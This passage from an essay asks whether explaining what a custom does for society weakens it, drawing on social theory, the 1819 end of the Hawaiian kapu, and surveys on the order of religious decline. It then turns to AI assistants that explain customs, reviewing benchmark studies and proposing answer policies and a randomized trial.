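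The philosopher Stephen Turner, in *The tradition of post-tradition*, objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute. If giving a reason turns a tradition into something else by definition, no number of surviving traditions could count against Giddens. The rabbis of the Talmud, who argued about the reasons for a king's marriage laws, would also count as having left tradition. And the definition does not imply that anyone will give up a custom. A family that can explain why it keeps shiva may still sit all seven days. Giddens needs the further claim that people who have chosen a custom are more willing to drop it, which is plausible but would need evidence.

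In *Legitimation Crisis*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1975) worried more about officials than about scholars. Governments need public support and try to get it by borrowing the authority of tradition, but he held that "there is no administrative production of meaning". The attempt defeats itself once people recognize what the government is doing. Scholars who interpret a tradition, and even critics who attack parts of it, can preserve its force because they still take its claims seriously. The tradition loses that force when someone treats it as a tool.

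Habermas thought that planning could do this kind of harm even when nobody intended it. School authorities used to write down a canon that had developed without planning. Once they plan a curriculum, everyone can see that it could have been different, and the authorities have to justify what people used to take for granted.

By this standard, a rabbi can safely explain shiva to his congregation, but a health ministry that promoted shiva to reduce spending on grief counselling would damage the custom. This distinction fits job seekers' distrust of a company's business case for diversity. However, Habermas offered an argument without measurements, and he did not think it showed that a crisis was inevitable.

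Other sociologists doubt that tradition is disappearing. The American sociologist Edward Shils wrote in 1981, in a passage quoted by *On Tradition, Communication and Social Reproduction* (2015), that people keep old practices because these seem natural and right, and hardly notice their connection with the past. *Detraditionalization*, edited by Paul Heelas, Lash and Morris, collects essays from several sides of the dispute. In the introduction, Heelas contrasts the radical thesis, that individual choice is replacing tradition, with the view that people maintain, rebuild and invent some traditions while others fade. The second view fits the facts more easily, but it does not explain why a particular custom fades.

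### The end of the Hawaiian taboos

In 1819, Hawaiians gave up a large part of their religion within a few months. Under a system of rules called *kapu*, the Hawaiian form of the word "taboo", men and women had to eat apart, women could not eat pork or bananas, and ordinary people had to keep their distance from high chiefs. Breaking a rule, even by accident, could mean death.

King Kamehameha I, who had united the islands, died in May. By custom, many of the rules lapsed while people mourned a high chief, and his successor then restored them. The new king, Liholiho, tried to do so, but his mother, Keōpūolani, opposed him. So did Kaʻahumanu, the most powerful of the old king's widows, who now shared power with Liholiho. That autumn, men and women of the court ate together, and official worship at the temples ended.

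The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1981 that the rules were abolished so easily because nobody could still say what they were for. He cited Captain Cook's sailors, who had asked forty years earlier why men and women could not eat together and learned only that it was taboo. He concluded that the people they asked did not really understand the word. Drawing on the anthropologists Franz Steiner and Mary Douglas, he suggested that taboos often have a history in two stages. At first people hold beliefs about the world that make sense of the rules, but later they forget those beliefs, and the rules look like arbitrary prohibitions that a king can abolish.

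MacIntyre's concern was the reverse of the worry that explaining a custom will weaken it. He thought the Hawaiians' rules were in danger because people had too few reasons for them, and that such rules need a new status quickly if they are to survive. An explanation of their function might provide that status, but it would not restore the old beliefs. A chief who learned that separate meals kept the ranks of society distinct would still not know why the gods cared whether people ate separately.

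MacIntyre admitted that his reading was speculative, and the evidence for it is thin. Cook recorded the word "taboo" in Tonga, about 3,000 miles from Hawaii. Sailors who knew only a few words of the language could easily have missed an explanation, or the islanders may have preferred not to give one. The Hawaiians seem to have had reasons for at least some of the rules, since they thought breaking a *kapu* could steal or threaten a chief's *mana*, or spiritual power. The late king's nephew Kekuaokalani also took up arms to defend the old religion and died in battle that December, which counts against MacIntyre's claim that the abolition had little social consequence.

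Historians have paid more attention to foreigners, disease and the court. The Objective Standard's *The Need for Philosophy in the Islands of the Blessed* dates the crisis in Hawaiian religion from Cook's arrival in January 1778. Over the next forty years, Hawaiians saw sailors ignore the *kapu* without coming to harm, and some Hawaiian women ate forbidden food on board the ships. Foreign diseases, including an epidemic in 1804, killed a great many people, and the temple rites did not stop them. Anyone could see this evidence against the beliefs behind the rules without hearing a theory of what the rules did for society.

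The people who ended the *kapu* also stood to gain politically. The rules kept women out of the main temples, where chiefs conducted some of their most important business, and so limited even Kaʻahumanu. Kekuaokalani had inherited the care of the old king's war god, and could have used its rites to gather a following against Liholiho. Ending the worship deprived him of that advantage. Hewahewa, the high priest, supported the change, so the rebels could not claim that the whole priesthood was on their side.

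Turner quotes the American sociologist Robert Bellah, who thought modernization helped people express "doubts and demands that were already just below the surface of consciousness". Contact with foreigners may have done this for Hawaiian women. If Kaʻahumanu saw that the eating rules helped keep women from power, she understood one of their functions, and that gave her a good reason to want them gone.

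The period of mourning also helps to explain the speed of the collapse. Hawaiians broke the rules whenever a high chief died, so in 1819 nobody had to persuade them to start. The court only had to prevent the rules from coming back. When the king ate with women in public, everyone who had kept the *kapu* for fear of punishment learned that he would no longer punish them for breaking it. American missionaries did not arrive until the following spring, so their preaching cannot have caused the collapse.

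### The order in which religion declines

One royal court can't show what usually happens. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from 111 countries to compare adults under 40 with older ones on whether they attended worship weekly, called religion very important in their lives, and identified with a religion.

In very religious countries where decline seems to have begun, such as Senegal, younger people differ from their elders mainly in attending services less. In countries at a middle stage, they also consider religion less important and are less likely to claim one. In very secular countries, such as Denmark, few people of any age attend, and the main difference is that fewer of the young claim a religion. Stolz and colleagues conclude that attendance declines first across generations, then the importance people give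 to religion, then belonging. A second set of surveys, from 58 countries, showed much the same pattern. In an interview with LIVES, a Swiss research centre, Jörg Stolz said that attendance declines first because it takes the most time and energy.

The researchers mostly compare countries at one time and treat the differences as stages that each country passes through. They checked this against 17 countries with surveys going back as far as 1981, and estimated that the whole process takes close to 250 years. That estimate extrapolates far beyond forty years of data, and South Africa went against the pattern by becoming more religious on all three measures. Where hardly anyone attends weekly, there also can't be a large gap in attendance between young and old, so any gap has to appear on another measure.

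The finding is still useful, because the theories differ about what should change first.

| Theory | What should change first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation weakens motives | People learn what a custom does and feel less bound by it | They keep it less strictly |
| Disenchantment (Weber) | People come to believe that calculation can master everything | They stop using rites to get results |
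| Reflexivity (Giddens) | People begin to choose and justify their customs | They may keep them or drop them |
| Official use (Habermas) | Governments or businesses use a tradition for their own ends | It loses its hold on people |
| Lost rationale (MacIntyre) | People forget the beliefs behind the rules | The rules look arbitrary and fall when someone challenges them |
| Existential security | Life becomes safer | People who grow up safe feel less need of religion |
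| Fewer visible acts of commitment | Parents do less for their religion | Their children believe less |

Taken at face value, the surveys fit the last row best, since people stop practising before they stop calling religion important, but this order may be only weak evidence about the cause. Suppose that members of a family attend weekly if their commitment is at least 8 on a scale of 10, call religion very important if it is at least 5, and claim a religion if it is at least 2. If their commitment falls slowly from 9 to 1 over several generations, they will stop attending weekly, then stop calling religion very important, then stop claiming a religion, whether the cause was sociologists' explanations, pensions or Sunday football.

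The order of decline counts against one way in which explanation might have worked. Someone who accepts that worship really exists to hold the community together still has a reason to attend, because attendance is what holds it together, but he has lost a reason to care about God. If many people had reacted like this, surveys should show that the importance people gave religion fell while attendance stayed fairly high, but Stolz and colleagues found the opposite.

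### Safer lives and fewer sacrifices

The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued in *Sacred and Secular* (2004) that people need religion less when they grow up without fear of hunger, disease or early death. Stolz and colleagues describe a related process, in which medicine replaces religious healing and the welfare state replaces religious reassurance. In both accounts, people come to need the custom's benefits less, even if nobody has explained those benefits to them.

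More developed countries tend to be more secular, and the youngest adults in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali are about as religious as their elders or more so. It is hard to isolate a cause because the usual index of human development combines income and life expectancy with years of schooling. People in richer countries are safer, and they have also heard more explanations. Stolz and colleagues say that nobody has yet disentangled the causes. Israel is an exception that helps a little to separate safety from exposure to explanations. Its people are well educated and have easy access to secular accounts of Judaism, but younger Israelis are not less religious in the way the model predicts. The researchers attribute this partly to the large families of very religious Jews and partly to conflict with Muslim populations, which makes religion more prominent in Israeli life.

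The anthropologist Jonathan Lanman has argued that children come to believe in God largely by watching adults make sacrifices for their faith. A father who gets up early every Sunday for church or gives away money he could use is more convincing than one who only says he believes. Researchers call such acts credibility-enhancing displays. In American surveys that Lanman published with Michael Buhrmester, adults who remembered seeing more of these displays in childhood were more likely to believe in God, even after accounting for their general religious upbringing. The surveys relied on memory, however, and believers may remember their parents as more devout than they were.

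Stolz and colleagues think this could explain how decline passes from parents to children. As secular institutions solve more of their problems, parents may keep teaching religion but stop acting on it, and their children may conclude that it doesn't matter much. The same could happen with shiva if a girl's parents praise the custom but never visit mourners.

The pandemic gave some indication of what happens when outside events interrupt a practice. *Turning toward or away from God* reports on 90 people who said they became less devout during COVID-19. Of these, 62 blamed a lack of worship, and 55 mentioned being unable to attend services. One person did not feel much like "attending" a mass on television. Others in the same study became more devout, and people are not always good judges of why they have changed. But for many of the 90, being unable to go to church seems to have been enough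 to make them less devout, without anyone persuading them.

### Explanations that follow the change

Stolz and colleagues expect people to justify giving up parts of their religion as they do so, though they present this as an implication of their model, not a finding. Someone who stops attending services may say that he can be a good believer without them. When religion no longer matters to him, he may say that he still belongs by tradition. After he has left altogether, he may say that he still has good values. The Pittsburgh Platform likewise justified what many Reform Jews were already doing.

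If explanations often come after a custom has begun to decline, a historian who finds both can easily mistake the effect for the cause. But a justification given afterward may cause further decline in the next generation. A father who tells his children that church is really about being a good person is explaining its function in a way that makes church optional. His children may accept this explanation more readily than he does, because they have never known anything else.

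### Customs that survived being explained

Few governments have tried harder to explain religion away than the Soviet Union's. Karl Marx had called religion the opium of the people, and Soviet schools and universities taught for decades a hostile account of its function, that it consoled the oppressed and kept them obedient. After 1990, religion revived in many of the countries where people had learned this explanation. Stolz and colleagues report that younger and older people in Russia, Serbia, Georgia and Tajikistan differ little in how religious they are, and that in some countries in this group younger people are more religious.

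The states also closed churches and punished believers, so the revival doesn't show what explanation alone would have done. Many people had good reason to distrust anything the party taught. Poland, Lithuania and the Czech Republic, where people had heard similar teaching, show the usual pattern of decline. The researchers suggest this is because the first group of countries went through a nationalist revival and the second did not. This explanation is post hoc, but if it is right, national feeling mattered more than decades of lessons about what religion is for.

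Scots kept wearing kilts and clan tartans after the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper argued in 1983 that the modern kilt was an eighteenth-century invention and that the system of clan tartans came later still. *Tradition* (1999), Giddens's BBC lecture on how old customs change, begins with the kilts, clan tartans and bagpipes that Scots take to be ancient. In 2008 the Scottish Parliament passed a law to set up an official register of tartans, and people have continued to add new designs.

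A man who wears a kilt to his wedding wants to look Scottish, and he does whether or not his ancestors wore kilts. The kilt's survival therefore suggests that people can learn a custom's history and still keep the custom. But wearing a kilt takes little effort beyond hiring it, and he gains nothing by leaving it to other guests to wear one. That makes the kilt weak evidence about the fishing village, where each household could gain by breaking the rule. The religious revivals are better evidence there, because regular worship takes a lot of effort.

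### How much explanation can account for

Social science is unlikely to have started the decline, because most of it came too late. According to Stolz and colleagues, church attendance in Europe began to fall in the nineteenth century, and religion then became less important to people. Durkheim published his theory of religion in 1912, Merton wrote about latent functions in the mid-twentieth century, and few of the people who had stopped going to church would have read either. Philosophers had been explaining religion for much longer, and the general confidence that Weber described may have spread without books. But that confidence is hard to measure, and it grew at the same time as cities, wages and medicine.

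Explanation is more likely to have affected the later stages of the decline. Religious belonging in Europe began to fall only in the 1960s, when far more people had studied at universities and could have met an account of religion as a social institution. But most of those who left had parents who rarely attended services, so explanation may not be why they left. The same caution applies to Williams's example of chastity.

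Governments have found it hard to reverse the trend, which is roughly what Habermas would expect. State policy in South Korea in the late 1960s and 1970s helped revive Protestantism and Buddhism, but the revival did not last. A campaign that praised religion for its social benefits would face the same difficulty, and it would not make parents any less busy on Sundays.

In many families, all of these causes probably operate at different times. For example, a grandmother goes to church every week. Her son takes a job with Sunday shifts and stops going, though he still calls himself a believer. When his daughter asks why they never go, he tells her that church is mainly a way of bringing people together, and she joins a choir instead. His explanation may have influenced her choice, but it had nothing to do with why he stopped going.

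## Should AI assistants explain what a community's customs are for?

A girl who wonders why people go to church can now ask an AI assistant instead of her father. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, cites an OpenAI figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. If one in a hundred of them asked about a custom in a given week, nine million people would be asking, which is more than most sociologists reach in a lifetime.

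### How an answer differs from a book

A man who asks an assistant about shiva may well be deciding that evening whether to go, whereas people usually read Durkheim on mourning when nobody they know has just died. If explanations weaken a motive mainly while people have them in mind, as the cracker experiments suggested, they do the most damage when an assistant is most likely to give them.

Once he knows that the visits are for company, he can also mention that the house will be full tonight and then ask whether he is really needed. Unlike a book, an assistant can help him apply Durkheim to his own plans, and it may put Solomon's reasoning better than he could himself. A rabbi would notice if half the congregation asked to be excused on Tuesday, but an assistant usually answers each person without knowing what the others have asked.

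A private conversation with an assistant may do less harm than a sermon to what people expect of one another. People who hear a sermon know that their neighbours heard it too, but they don't know what their neighbours have asked an assistant. On the other hand, someone who would be ashamed to ask his rabbi why he should bother with a custom can ask an assistant.

A popular model also gives similar answers to many people. Suppose a thousand rabbis each explain shiva to their congregations in their own way, and one explanation in twenty leads people to give up the custom. About fifty congregations will lose it. If all thousand congregations rely on one model instead, and its usual answer has a one-in-twenty chance of having this effect, the expected loss is the same. But then either every congregation is at risk or none is, and if every one is, there are no unaffected congregations for comparison.

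Finally, an assistant can produce a plausible function for almost any custom, even without evidence. Models make mistakes even on questions where experts can check the answers. *JaleesBench* (2026) cites a test of Islamic law on which the best model was right 68% of the time and made things up 21% of the time. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for checking an explanation of what a funeral does for a village.

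### What assistants leave out

In May 2026, the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), a group of universities, reported that models seldom mention religion when people ask for advice. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) collected 343 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. They asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. Each person rated ten questions from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The researchers then put 150 of the questions to 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Gemini also checked all the answers for any mention of religion.

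Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that, depending on the topic, people expected religion in 45% to 59% of answers and models mentioned it in 5% to 16%. On grief, people expected it in 59% of answers and models mentioned it in 16%. On ethical questions, such as whether friends may lie to each other, the figures were 45% and 5%.

The researchers chose those 150 questions because they showed the greatest mismatch, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. The average rating was also only about 3, or "maybe", and Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that people's expectations and models' behavior are not directly comparable. The checking may have been too strict, since one answer they print as an example of silence about religion suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". People also often expected religion in an answer about the age of the universe, though "13.8 billion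 years" is an acceptable answer.

All four universities in the consortium have religious ties. Brigham Young University belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, Baylor is Baptist, Notre Dame is Catholic and Yeshiva is Jewish. Twenty-six of the 150 questions came from Latter-day Saint materials. The researchers therefore have a stake in the result, although their non-religious participants also thought religion was moderately relevant.

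The study's finding is relevant to explaining customs, although models were not asked to explain any. One question was how to support a mother who has lost her child. An answer that suggests meals and company without mentioning prayer describes what mourning visits do but omits the reasons many visitors would give for making them. Someone who regularly gets such answers might conclude that the visits were only ever for company, even without reading that in any answer.

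Models may also favor some traditions over others. The consortium's *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) concerns people considering conversion. According to BYU, nearly every model was biased towards Catholicism and against Jehovah's Witnesses, and models from Anthropic and Meta were the least biased. If explanations of customs have the same bias, a Witness who asks why her congregation doesn't celebrate birthdays will get a less sympathetic answer than a Catholic who asks about Lent.

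### When an obligation becomes an option

Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for religious technology groups or at Notre Dame, tested something closer to the worry about customs in *FaithfulBench*. In each of its 555 dilemmas, a user asks an assistant for advice on a matter his tradition has a view about. The dilemmas came from seven religious traditions and, for comparison, Western philosophy. After the assistant's first answer, the user pushed for the answer he wanted. Two AI judges then scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would say).

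In some conversations, the model had no information about the user's faith. Others included either one line saying that he was a practising member or a longer guide to the tradition. The table shows the average scores after the user pushed back.

| Model | Faith not stated | Faith stated in one line | With a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
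| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

When the models did not know the user's faith, they did worst on Catholic and Sunni Muslim dilemmas, scoring just below zero on average. In one Sunni Muslim dilemma, a new employee has a weekly meeting that clashes with Friday prayers, and he wants to pray alone at his desk instead. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly explained that the congregational prayer is an obligation. It then told him, "Only you can decide if deferring Jumu'ah for this season is acceptable".

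Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the low-scoring conversations and found that models across the sample presented binding rules as options, treated guilt as something to relieve, and treated vows that had become inconvenient as renegotiable. The researchers attribute this to the conventions of secular counselling, though they describe it as their own reading and not a formal count. The assistant invited the employee to weigh his duty against his convenience without telling him what Friday prayer does for Muslims. So a developer that worried only about functional explanations would miss a more direct way assistants can weaken a custom.

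A high score does not always mean good advice, because the judges had to treat each tradition's texts as correct. In one case, a Catholic who had to make medical decisions for a dying father, in a place where assisted dying was legal, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to set the faith aside and say what was sensible. Terra did so, and scored −1 for giving weight to the father's own choice. Someone who thinks an adult may ask for a secular opinion would score that answer higher. Also, no human raters scored the conversations.

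Religious people seem willing to ask chatbots for moral advice. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in 2025 and found that the more religious ones were more open to it, mainly because they tend to seek moral advice from many sources. Each of the two surveys included only four Jews and four Muslims, so the result is weak evidence about the communities whose laws this debate often concerns. Zheng and colleagues also cite 2023 research in which robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment, but such robots may put people off for reasons unrelated to explanation.

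None of these studies of AI advice checked whether anyone changed how they kept a custom after reading an answer. Wingate and colleagues leave the study of ritual to future work.

### Who bears the cost

The case for explaining a custom is clearest when the custom disadvantages the person asking about it. Suppose a woman's family leaves its land only to sons, and she asks an assistant why. The elders say the ancestors wanted it that way. A historian might add that the rule keeps the land under men's control. If the assistant gave her only the elders' reason, it would be helping them keep the land from her.

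Explanation can also help people who want to keep a custom. A teenager whose classmates ask why he fasts needs an answer. If neither his parents nor an assistant can give him a reason, he may decide there isn't one. MacIntyre thought the Hawaiian taboos became so easy to abolish because people could no longer give a reason for them.

The case for restraint is stronger when the decision harms other people. A man who skips shiva because he decides he isn't needed frees up his evening but leaves the mourners with one fewer visitor. His right to make up his own mind matters less here than the woman's did, because much of the effect falls on the mourners. An assistant hears only his side, and if it has also given him a false account of the custom, the mourners have no chance to correct it. Once too few people are left to sustain the custom, it may not recover even if someone later corrects the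 account.

But refusing to explain would not help the mourners much. The man could find Durkheim's theory with an ordinary search, probably without the caveats. Restraint is more useful when an assistant is deciding what to volunteer and how to respond to someone who wants an exception.

### Four ways to answer

A policy of never explaining what customs are for is hard to reconcile with what the two largest developers say they want from their assistants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) includes honesty in one of the five core values of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what a model knows and is uncertain about, and that another value, human agency, means strengthening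 people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. In its January 2026 summary of the constitution it wrote for Claude, Anthropic says Claude should treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

An assistant that claimed not to know any sociology of mourning would be lying. One that refused to discuss it would suggest there was something to hide, as the official's silence about the oath did. The second assistant would also have to decide which truths people are better off not knowing. That is Sidgwick's esoteric morality applied to a much larger audience than his. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it did not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It was explaining why its models should not choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, but the same reluctance should apply to choosing which customs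 people may understand.

A second policy is to explain a custom's function only when someone asks. If a man asked when to arrive and what to bring, the assistant would tell him about visiting hours and food. If he asked what the visits do for a family, it would answer fully. This policy is honest, and it keeps the explanation away from people who just want to follow the custom.

"Why do we do this?" is hard to answer because it has two meanings. A child who asks why her family sits on the floor probably wants to know what her tradition teaches, while a sociology student who asks the same question wants to know what social function the custom serves. An assistant that always assumed the second meaning would explain the custom's function to the child without realizing she hadn't asked about it.

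A third policy deals with this by having the assistant give the participants' reasons first, then present the function as a hypothesis, with the evidence on it. If asked why people sit shiva, an assistant could reply that Jewish tradition makes comforting mourners a duty and that many visitors also want to honour the dead. It could add that some sociologists think mourning customs hold a community together, and that studies of whether funeral rites ease grief have had mixed results. This answer is accurate and doesn't imply that the function is the only real purpose. It also fits OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty.

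Participants rarely agree on a single reason, so the assistant has to choose among their reasons too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes several ways for a model to handle disagreement, including Overton pluralism, where it presents the range of views people hold, and distributional pluralism, where it gives each answer as often as people do. If 70% of a congregation visits out of duty, 20% from habit and 10% to comfort the family, a distributional model would answer "duty" seven times in ten. Someone who asks once would hear only one of the reasons, so presenting all three serves them better.

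To explain customs well, developers need to find out what participants say about them, because a model can be as wrong about why Jews visit mourners as about what the visits achieve. The completeness of the answer also matters more than its order. The woman who cannot inherit should hear the elders' reasons, but an answer that left out who gains from the rule would mislead her.

The fourth policy is to adapt the answer to whether the person asking belongs to the community. *FaithfulBench* suggests that this makes a large difference, since one line about the user's faith raised every model's average score. OpenAI's new Spec also has a section on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want.

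Knowing someone's religion may not be enough, though. Kadous and colleagues first wrote a single guide for six Protestant families. With this guide, models averaged +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas but only +0.32 on Methodist ones. The researchers then answered 50 ordinary pastoral questions using the texts of each of seven Protestant traditions. The practical advice was the same across traditions for 78% of the questions and differed in substance for 16%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes the related point that a model may change its answer based on the user's group without representing that group's views faithfully.

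A member may also want an outsider's view, especially if she has begun to doubt. If an assistant told outsiders what shiva does for a group but told Jews only that it was a duty, any Jew could discover the difference by asking again without mentioning their religion. Membership is a good reason to change the vocabulary and emphasis, and to explain a ruling as the tradition understands it, but not to leave out facts that everyone else can have.

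The second and third policies work best together, with adaptation limited in this way. They still don't settle how to answer the man who asks whether he can skip Tuesday. An assistant could tell him that the family may well have enough visitors, that other people may be making the same calculation, and that he could ask someone close to the family. If it matters to him, the assistant could add that tradition treats the visit as a duty. This gives him information he needs without exaggerating the harm one absence would do.

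The developers' documents leave room for this answer but don't require it. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in Claude's constitution or in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. The new version adds a default about following relevant social norms, which could favour the mourners, while honesty and agency favour a full explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A custom that benefits people other than the one asking is a difficult case, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

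### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could test these policies on a custom whose observance they can count, such as visiting mourners. Suppose several synagogues give their members an assistant that answers questions about mourning and sends them a short message when someone in the congregation dies. In one group of synagogues, the message gives only practical details. In a second, it adds what sociologists think the visits do for a community. In a third, it gives the participants' own reasons for visiting first, then presents the function as a hypothesis, with the evidence for and against it.

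The researchers should randomize whole synagogues, because members talk to one another and notice who visits mourners. With the families' permission, they should record who visits over a year, rather than rely on what people say they intend to do. They should also ask members how many others they expect to visit, and ask mourners whether the visits comforted them, since an explanation could spoil the comfort without reducing the number of visitors.

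Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 40% of members normally visit after a death, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%. They would need about 1,470 people per group if each person decided independently. But members of a congregation influence one another. With 100 participants in each synagogue and a correlation of 0.02 between their decisions, the requirement roughly triples, to about 4,400 people, or 44 synagogues, per group. The three groups would need 132 synagogues in total.

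Researchers could test timing within the second and third groups by giving a random half of the members the explanation months before any death and only the practical details afterwards. If visits fell only among those who read the explanation on the day, that would support the idea that explanations do harm while people are thinking about them. Developers could then have assistants avoid raising a custom's function when someone is deciding whether to follow it, but discuss it freely at other times.

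Every message would have to be true, and the assistant would have to answer direct questions honestly in all three groups. Members of the first group could learn the custom's function by asking the assistant or looking elsewhere, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Members would also need to know beforehand that the study compares explanations of the custom. This might make them all think about its purpose, but it would affect the three groups equally. The researchers should agree with the synagogues on how large a fall in visits would end the study early, since fewer visits would hurt the mourners.

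Even a clear result would apply most directly to people who receive an explanation without asking for one. People who ask may already have doubts, and an explanation could persuade some of them to stay. Researchers could study them by randomizing the answers the assistant gives to members who ask why they should visit, but few members may ask in any one year. Absence from a shiva is also fairly easy to notice, whereas a similar trial in fishing villages would need to count boats at night, because people who say they respect a reef closure may be breaking it.
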